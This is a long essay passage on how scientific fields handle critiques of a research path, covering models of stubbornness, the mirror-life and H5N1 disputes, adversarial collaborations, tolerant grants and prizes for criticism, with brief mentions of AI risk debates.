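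Several critics made arguments that don't depend on anyone's motives. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, thought the warnings could sell the product even if the danger was real and no one meant them as marketing. Lennard argued that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms, whatever the executives believe. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argued that sincere fears were leading to rules that would leave an unaccountable few in control of AI. Readers can assess these claims by looking at what gets reported and what the rules would do, without first deciding whether Amodei is honest.

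### How stubbornness can serve a field

A stake can also keep researchers working on something that deserves more time. The historian Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists need to commit to a shared framework of theory and method, which he called a paradigm. If they gave it up at the first difficulty, they would never do the detailed work that shows where it fails.

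Astronomy has examples of commitment to a theory succeeding and failing. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity, looked for an unseen planet and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, some looked for another planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with a new theory of gravity. Nobody could have known in advance which problem would need a new theory.

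In "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher considered whole fields rather than individual researchers. Suppose 100 researchers want to solve a problem and have an 80 per cent chance of success if they all use method A. If ten of them move to a less promising method, B, the chance that A succeeds falls to 78 per cent, but B has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 82.4 per cent (1 − 0.22 × 0.80), so the field does better with a few people on the weaker method.

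If everyone chose the more promising method, nobody would work on B. Kitcher pointed out that ambition can solve this problem. In the example, each researcher using B has about a 1.2 per cent chance of getting the credit, compared with 0.8 per cent for each researcher using A, because so few people work on B. This assumes that if both methods work, each is equally likely to succeed first. Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first encourages scientists to divide their efforts well.

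These arguments can justify working on an unpopular idea, but they don't justify believing it. A researcher can accept that A is more promising and still work on B. The arguments also support the ten people on the less popular path more than the other 90. Someone in a crowded field who rejects a critique can't appeal to Kitcher, because the field could probably do without them.

### Zollman's model

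A field that agrees too fast can settle on the worse theory. Zollman (2007) studied this danger with a computer simulation adapted from economics. In its simplest form, the model works as follows:

1. Scientists choose between two treatments. They all know that A works half the time. B works slightly more often, but they don't know this, and they start with different levels of confidence in it.
2. Each scientist repeatedly tries whichever treatment they think is better.
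3. They share the results with the colleagues they are connected to, and everyone who sees the results adjusts their confidence in B.
4. Anyone who now prefers the other treatment switches to it, and the cycle begins again.

Even if B works 55 per cent of the time, ten trials will produce fewer than five successes about one time in four. When every scientist sees every result, a few such unlucky runs can persuade all of them to abandon B at once. Nobody then tests B again, and trials of A provide no evidence about B, so the scientists never discover their mistake. If each scientist hears from only a few colleagues, discouraging results spread more slowly, and some scientists may keep testing B long enough to find that it is better. Zollman found that less-informed communities were sometimes more reliable but took longer to reach the right answer.

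Stubborn scientists can have the same effect as poor communication, because they keep testing B after a bad result. But in a 2010 paper quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Zollman wrote that limited information and extreme starting beliefs together "make the diversity too stable" and can leave the community worse off than either would alone.

Zollman illustrated the danger with research on stomach ulcers. After a study in the 1950s failed to find bacteria in patients' stomachs, most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that bacteria cause most of them, and won the 2005 Nobel Prize in medicine. Other philosophers have questioned whether fast communication caused researchers to drop the idea, and whether there are many similar cases in history.

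The result also depends on the model's settings. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that poor communication helps mainly when the problem is hard, for instance because the community is small, the treatments differ little or each round brings little data. In the simulations for *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), scientists agreed on the wrong answer only when the problem was hard and everyone was connected to everyone else.

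The reason for persisting matters too. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) models scientists who prefer to do what their neighbours do, a preference that generally makes the community worse at finding the truth. Zollman's argument therefore better supports scientists who hold out against their colleagues than those who stay on a path because their colleagues do. It also assumes that stubborn scientists keep running honest tests and sharing the results, as Vohs did with ego depletion.

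### When evaluators favour their own side

George Akerlof and Pascal Michaillat modelled a more harmful kind of stubbornness in "Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences" (2018). In their model, two paradigms compete, and one describes reality better than the other. Tenured scientists decide which younger scientists get tenure, and they favour candidates who share their paradigm. Power can correct this bias. It is the probability that unbiased evaluators would refuse tenure to a follower of the false paradigm. The term comes from statistics, where power is the chance that a test will detect a real effect. "The Natural Selection of Bad Science" (2016) explains that researchers can publish more by running low-power studies, but that this fills the literature with false findings.

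A simplified example shows how the false paradigm can spread. In one field, 80 per cent of professors and 80 per cent of tenure candidates follow it. A randomly chosen professor judges each candidate, and professors approve 60 per cent of candidates who share their paradigm and 40 per cent of those who don't. Out of 100 candidates, about 45 followers of the false paradigm and nine followers of the better one get tenure. The false paradigm's share rises from 80 per cent among existing professors to 84 per cent among new ones, even though nobody has found any evidence for it.

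If the evidence disqualifies half of the false paradigm's followers who would otherwise have passed, the paradigm's share among the new professors falls to 72 per cent. In this example, the better paradigm gains ground only if the evidence disqualifies more than about a fifth of those followers. Akerlof and Michaillat similarly concluded that the false paradigm may prevail when power is low, and that only an increase in power can then start a move towards the better one.

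Stubbornness has opposite effects in the two models because only Akerlof and Michaillat's scientists control other people's careers. Continuing to test an unpopular treatment preserves an alternative for other researchers, while refusing to hire its supporters removes that alternative. Azoulay and colleagues found tentative evidence of such gatekeeping. Outsiders' output did not rise after a star scientist's death where the star's collaborators had often served on grant panels, though that estimate was imprecise.

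Much of AI safety research probably has little power to distinguish methods that work from those that don't, because nobody can yet test whether a method would control an AI far more capable than people. Mentors and grantmakers have to rely on their own judgement when choosing newcomers, and may find people who share their assumptions more convincing. The field's many rival approaches offer some protection, as long as the same few people don't select newcomers for all of them.

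## What makes researchers more likely to act on a critique?

Twice in the past fifteen years, biologists have had to respond to the charge that their research could cause a catastrophe. In the dispute that began in 2011 over making flu viruses more contagious, the leading researchers defended their work and other scientists organised against them. In 2024, scientists who had hoped to build mirror-image cells argued publicly that nobody should build them. Two cases can't show why the responses differed, but comparing them suggests some conditions that help researchers act on a critique. Scientists and funders have also tried to create such conditions, with mixed results.

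### Giving up mirror cells

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, but life almost always uses only one. A mirror cell would use the opposite form throughout. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists (who design and build living systems) and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who attended, remembered that everybody "thought this was cool" (Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). That year, a team that included Kate Adamala, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota, won grants of around $4 million to pursue the idea, Zadeh reports in *The Doomsday Organism*.

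Mirror bacteria might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them, because immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria recognise their targets partly by the handedness of their molecules. Chemists at Purdue University briefly raised this critique in 1992, but biologists didn't take it seriously because a mirror microbe seemed so far off. Glass recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended the 2019 meeting. Chemists and biologists also knew little of each other's progress. Pride and money may have played a part, but nobody present had the training to develop the objection, so the group hadn't reached even the first level of uptake.

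People outside the field revived the concern about mirror life. Open Philanthropy began compiling files on catastrophic biological risks in about 2016, and in 2019 it started funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to work on biosecurity. Esvelt grew worried about mirror life, and in February 2022 he explained why to David Relman, an infectious disease specialist at Stanford, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Neither Relman nor the ecologists and immunologists he asked found one.

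Relman and the chemist Jack Szostak then worked with a group that included Adamala to look for an argument that mirror life would not be so dangerous. They asked experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Adamala told Zadeh that nobody had told her she must stop, and that the change was "very gradual". When Relman and a colleague from Open Philanthropy visited Glass in early 2024, Glass at first thought the danger couldn't be real. As they went through the arguments and counterarguments, he began to feel ill because much of his work over 20 years might be helping make a catastrophe possible.

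In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Glass and Adamala, published a warning in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass describe themselves as passionate defenders of free research, but put mirror life in the same class as experiments with live smallpox.

The way the critique reached Adamala and Glass may have made them more likely to act on it. Respected colleagues brought it to them privately and asked them to test it, which is easier to do fairly than responding to an accusation. The task also resembled the exercise that reduced bias among students assigned sides in a lawsuit, who had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The former enthusiasts then wrote the published warning themselves, so they could gain standing by accepting the critique. This account relies on their own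 recollections, though, and the warning's author list leaves out anyone who took part in the discussions and remained unconvinced.

### The dispute over flu viruses

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that he had made the H5N1 bird flu virus contagious among laboratory mammals. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reached a similar conclusion with a different experiment. The US government had funded the work, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. People came to call such research *gain-of-function*, although biologists also use that term for many harmless experiments.

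Fouchier himself helped cause the alarm. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called the experiment "stupid" and described the result as probably "one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". By then he and Kawaoka had submitted their papers. A government advisory board asked the journals to leave out details that could help someone misuse the research. In March 2012, after considering revised versions, the board voted to recommend full publication of both papers, unanimously for one and 12 to 6 for the other.

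Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues had meanwhile agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, until the same scientists declared it over. According to Epstein (2025) in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, they defended the safety and importance of their research throughout and said the pause would allow time for debate. Like Gell-Mann when he changed the wording of his physics paper, they changed what they did without agreeing that their critics were right.

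In 2014, safety failures at US government laboratories revived the argument, although none of them involved a deliberately enhanced virus. Scientists in the Cambridge Working Group urged colleagues to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until someone had properly assessed the risks and compared them with those of safer methods. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that research on dangerous pathogens was essential and could be safe. Members of either group now risked disappointing their colleagues if they changed their minds.

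The US government stopped funding some of this research in October 2014 and lifted the ban in 2017. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, told Zadeh that "a whole bunch of things got published" as soon as the ban ended, as if work had continued during it. Some of those papers may have reported older or exempted experiments. Still, the episode suggests that a funder can stop funding research for three years without persuading the researchers to accept the criticism of it.

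### What differed

| | Mirror cells | Flu viruses |
|---|---|---|
| How close the work was | Probably 10 to 30 years away | Finished, with papers submitted |
| Who raised the concern | A funder and a biosecurity researcher, then respected colleagues in private | Government advisers and other scientists, largely in public |
| What rested on it | A few million dollars in grants and a distant ambition | Papers in leading journals and a continuing research programme |
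| Other work available | Ordinary synthetic cells | Flu research that doesn't make viruses more contagious |

How close the researchers were to their goal may have mattered most. When Adamala and Glass gave up on making a mirror cell, no one had made one or built a reputation on it. Fouchier and Kawaoka would have had to give up a result they already had.

Adamala and Glass could also keep building ordinary synthetic cells, as both had for much of their careers. They dropped one application but kept their methods and colleagues, so they came closer to adjusting their research path than to leaving it. Virologists had other work too, but they argued that safer experiments couldn't answer the same questions. Career stage doesn't explain the different responses, since Glass, Fouchier and Kawaoka were all well established.

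The critiques themselves may have differed in strength. Adamala and Glass saw no benefit from mirror life that they couldn't get another way. Flu researchers could argue that nature might produce a contagious H5N1 strain anyway and that studying it first would help people prepare. A scientist with no career at stake could accept the case against mirror cells and doubt the case against flu experiments, so we can't tell from the outcomes how much incentives mattered.

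### Where to draw the line on mirror life

A young biologist who agrees today with the warning against creating mirror life gives up almost nothing, because the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large funders have said they won't pay for research leading to a mirror microbe. UNESCO has also recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Mirror life was still hypothetical in November 2026, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might need 10 to 30 years to create it. No research group is known to be trying, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026).

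Some scientists still think the warning about mirror life is exaggerated. Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues that mirror bacteria would struggle to find food and face fierce competition from natural organisms. He told Ornes that the danger was about "position 382 on my list" of threats to humanity. Alexander Titus, who sits on a US commission on biotechnology, told Zadeh that mirror life distracts from biological threats that people can measure.

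Many others are unsure how risky it would be to create mirror life. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports that when the organisers of a meeting of 125 biosafety officers, scientists, ethicists and policy staff asked this question, the largest group, 36 per cent, answered "don't know". Another 34 per cent said very or extremely risky, 27 per cent said moderately, and 3 per cent said slightly.

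The sharpest disagreement is over a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Adamala and others want research to stop short of building one, because once one exists, the remaining steps to a mirror organism might be fairly easy. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China has been trying to build a simplified one since 2016. In a comment in *Nature*, Zhu (2025) agreed that nobody should create organisms that endanger health or the environment, but said that mirror organisms were far beyond present science and that a mirror ribosome could greatly speed up drug discovery. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, also warned against restricting research too early, according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*.

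Zhu proposed a different checkpoint, the first self-replicating cell of ordinary handedness assembled from its parts. A mirror cell would be much harder to make, so there would still be time to write rules after that. Each proposal is convenient for the person making it. A ban on mirror ribosomes would end a project Zhu has pursued for a decade but leave most of Adamala's and Glass's work unaffected. Zhu's checkpoint would let his own project continue until researchers in Adamala's and Glass's field built such a cell.

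We would expect this if people's stakes affected where they saw danger. But each of them also knows the obstacles in their own field best and may overestimate progress in the other field. Zhu declared competing interests in the article, so readers can take them into account.

The people raising the alarm depend on funders too. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) helps to pay for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the nonprofit that organises much of the discussion. The fund also paid for a workshop at the US National Academies, according to the front matter of the Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). The workshop didn't produce agreement. The Academies recorded comments from speakers that a mirror ribosome might be a red line, that it was premature to choose ways to reduce the risk, and that natural barriers might prevent a mirror organism anyway.

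The 1992 warning might have stayed unread, though, without a funder that worried about unlikely catastrophes. Depending on funding can keep researchers on a path, but in this case the funder also paid outsiders to examine a research path for several years before anything had gone wrong.

### Kahneman's adversarial collaborations

Asking researchers to test a critique may help, but having them design the test with their critics might help more. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted this method, called *adversarial collaboration*, after tiring of exchanging attacks and replies in journals. Opponents agree in advance on an experiment and on what each side expects, often with a neutral arbiter, and then publish the result together.

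In 2001 Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig published one such test, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. When people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who cares about social justice, many judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Hertwig thought that people avoid this error if they estimate how many out of 100 such women fit each description, provided they don't misread the word "and". The pair tested two clearer phrases. Kahneman expected the error to persist when the women were described as bank tellers "and are" feminists, and both men expected it to disappear when they were described as bank tellers "who are" feminists. Both predictions were correct, but the two men still disagreed about what the results meant.

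Kahneman said in a 2022 lecture that people hardly ever change their minds about anything important, and that his collaborations with opponents had been no exception. He joked that his opponents seemed to become cleverer when a result went against them, because they found explanations so quickly. He still recommended such collaborations, which he thought produced better arguments and less anger.

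Kahneman's last collaboration went better. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton had reported that people's daily happiness stopped rising once their income reached about $75,000 a year, but in 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data with Mellers and reported in 2023 that happiness did level off, but only among the least happy people. The earlier studies had missed this because Kahneman and Deaton's yes-or-no questions couldn't distinguish contented people from very happy ones, and Killingsworth had looked only at averages.

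Each side admitted an error but kept part of its finding, which probably made the admission easier. Publishing together also meant neither had to admit a mistake alone, and researchers seem to overestimate how much such admissions harm them. Kahneman was nearly 90 and had a Nobel Prize, so he had little to lose.

Memory researchers from three laboratories with rival theories, led by Nelson Cowan, Robert Logie and Pierre Barrouillet, ran an adversarial collaboration for several years. They reported in 2020 that such work won't usually lead senior researchers to abandon their theories. Their collaboration did bring the theories closer together, because all of them had to explain the same growing set of results.

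### Testing two theories of consciousness

Research on consciousness shows why opponents need to agree on methods first. In 2022 Itay Yaron and colleagues examined 412 experiments that researchers had interpreted using one of four leading theories. Yaron's team could predict which theory an experiment would support from the researchers' choice of methods alone.

In April 2025, *Nature* published a joint test of two of those theories. Global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), which Stanislas Dehaene helped to develop, holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays an important role. Integrated information theory (IIT), founded by Giulio Tononi, equates consciousness with a system's capacity to integrate information. Its supporters expect to find the relevant activity mainly at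 the back of the brain.

Supporters of both theories worked with neutral researchers to agree on the experiment, the predictions and what each result would mean. They registered these before collecting data. The neutral researchers then showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each, and recorded their brain activity in three ways.

| Question | IIT's prediction | GNWT's prediction | Result |
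|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what someone sees? | Mainly at the back | In the prefrontal cortex as well | Both areas, but the prefrontal cortex revealed fewer details |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture | A burst when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Some activity at the back lasted, and the second burst was generally missing |
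| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | The front and back, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back, and some between front and back |

Each theory got some predictions right and an important one wrong, but neither side gave up. Supporters of each stressed its successes and offered reasons why the experiment might have missed the other predicted effects. For example, the electrodes inside the skull covered only parts of the brain, and participants had little reason to notice the moment a picture disappeared.

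Those reasons would have been more convincing if the supporters had raised them when they approved the design. But a theory can survive a failed prediction if the prediction depended on extra assumptions about where and when to look. Newton's theory, for example, survived even though Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, said it had been clear that no single experiment would decisively refute either theory.

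The collaboration didn't calm the field either. In September 2023, three months after the team announced its first results, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. Most of them hadn't helped agree on the test, so they hadn't committed to accepting its results.

Adversarial collaboration mainly addresses professional identity and motivated reasoning. Participants have to say what would count against their views before they know the result, which makes it harder to apply a stricter standard to unwelcome evidence afterwards. In these cases it led researchers to concede particular predictions, and sometimes to adjust a theory, but not to abandon one. It does not change the fact that salaries, grants and students depend on the theory, and it works only with people who agree to take part.

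A similar exercise about AI produced even less movement. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, by 2100. In its 2024 report, the median estimate was 20 per cent among the worried participants and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics, and neither group had moved much towards the other. They also looked for questions that events would answer by 2030, but learning the answer to one of the best was expected to close only about 1 point of the 20-point gap. Without an experiment that could soon provide strong evidence against either side, participants could understand each other and still have no reason to concede.

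Google DeepMind's interpretability team went further after a test it had set for itself, with no opponent involved. The result came within months, and the team could move to related work without anyone losing a job.

### Grants that allow early failure

A researcher who accepts a critique may still need several unproductive years to act on it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder, supports scientists rather than specific projects and lets them change direction. In the 1990s it appointed scientists for five years and usually renewed their appointments at least once. A typical NIH grant at the time funded one defined project for about three years, and scientists with poor early results had trouble renewing it.

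By the earlier calculation of what scientists give up when they switch research paths, three years of retraining can't be worthwhile for a scientist who is evaluated after three years, but it may be for one who is evaluated after ten.

Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared the two systems in 2011. They followed 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who relied largely on NIH grants. To make the groups more alike, they gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the Howard Hughes scientists before the appointments. They then compared how each group's work changed.

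The Howard Hughes scientists published 39 per cent more papers than expected and 96 per cent more papers that were among the top 1 per cent for citations. They also had more failures, publishing 35 per cent more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment. Their topics shifted further from their earlier work and towards newer subjects. These results are what one would expect if the appointments had encouraged them to take risks.

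The comparison can't show that tolerance of failure was the cause. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute also provided more money, more freedom and detailed feedback from eminent scientists, and it may have picked people with promising new ideas that their records didn't yet show.

A laboratory experiment isolates the incentive better. Ederer and Manso (2013) had participants run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, starting from a mediocre plan. They randomly assigned participants to one of three pay schemes: half of their profits in every round, half of their profits in only the last ten rounds, or a fixed wage. By the end, 80 per cent of those paid only for the last ten rounds had found the best place to sell, compared with 60 per cent of those on a fixed wage and 40 per cent of those who earned a share throughout. When participants risked dismissal for poor early results, they explored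 less. Changing plans in a simulation is much easier than admitting that a decade of research was mistaken, but the experiment shows that the timing of evaluation alone can affect whether people find a better plan.

Tolerant grants therefore ease funding dependence and the shortage of time that comes with short contracts. They help researchers adjust their work or leave a path, which is where adversarial collaboration usually stops helping. But they don't give researchers a reason to understand or concede a critique. Azoulay and colleagues measured whether scientists changed topics but not why they did, and a scientist could use the same freedom to pursue a discredited idea for ten years.

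### Prizes for criticism

In 2022, members of the effective altruism movement ran a contest for criticism of its ideas and organisations. It drew 341 entries, and the judges awarded about $120,000 to 31 of them. The top prizes went to work on cost-effectiveness models, including GiveWell's, and to a review of a report Open Philanthropy had used to think about when transformative AI might arrive. Nobody appears to have published a count of the decisions that changed because of the contest.

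While the contest was open, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that its rules favoured critics who already accepted most of the movement's assumptions. Scott Alexander, a blogger and psychiatrist, observed that psychiatrists happily applaud sweeping attacks on psychiatry but get annoyed when someone says that a particular treatment they use doesn't work. He worried that a prize for criticism could likewise attract broad complaints that everyone enjoys discussing and no one has to act on.

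One entry argued that the movement relied too much on very rich donors such as Sam Bankman-Fried and didn't recognise the conflict of interest. Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, about six weeks after the judges announced the winners. The entry didn't predict the fraud, and organisations could hardly have replaced such a large donor in a few weeks, but anyone could have read its warning before the collapse.

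A narrower critique did change a decision that year. Researchers at the Happier Lives Institute pointed out that GiveWell assumed the economic benefits of treating children for intestinal worms would last for decades without fading, although the data suggested a decline. GiveWell gave them $20,000. It expected to lower its estimate of the treatment's value by 10 to 30 per cent, and thought it would have granted a few million dollars less to such programmes if it had made the correction earlier. The critique concerned one number in a published model that GiveWell used to choose grants, so the consequences of accepting it were easy to see. GiveWell's staff also had other charities to recommend, and could keep doing the kind of work they were good at.

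In 2023, Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for essays on either of two questions that affected its AI grants: how likely someone was to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broadly human-level AI, by 2043, and how likely AGI was to cause an existential catastrophe through loss of control if it arrived by 2070. Of the six winning essays, one pointed out that interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting such AI within 30 years. Several others argued that the danger was smaller than many people in AI safety believed.

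The judges said they didn't endorse everything in the winning essays and had rewarded some for clearly stating views the judges rejected. That is a sensible way to judge essays, but an entrant could win without persuading anyone. The announcement listed no grants that had changed. Keeping the grants unchanged may have been right. AI has advanced very quickly since then, and a funder that had cut AI safety spending because of the essay about interest rates would probably have regretted it.

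Prizes make critics less dependent on other funding, because critics can earn money and recognition for work that might otherwise only make them enemies. Prizes do much less for the people being criticised, whose jobs and identities stay the same. Both contests helped the organisers understand objections, and perhaps concede some, but there is little evidence that either led to adjustments.

An earlier contest tried to tie prize money to a change of mind. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund announced that it saw a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI if AGI was developed. It offered $500,000 to anyone who persuaded it to move that figure below 7 or above 35 per cent, and $1.5 million for moving it below 3 or above 75 per cent. The judges would still have decided whether they had been persuaded, but outsiders could have seen whether the figure changed. FTX collapsed before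 the fund chose any winners.
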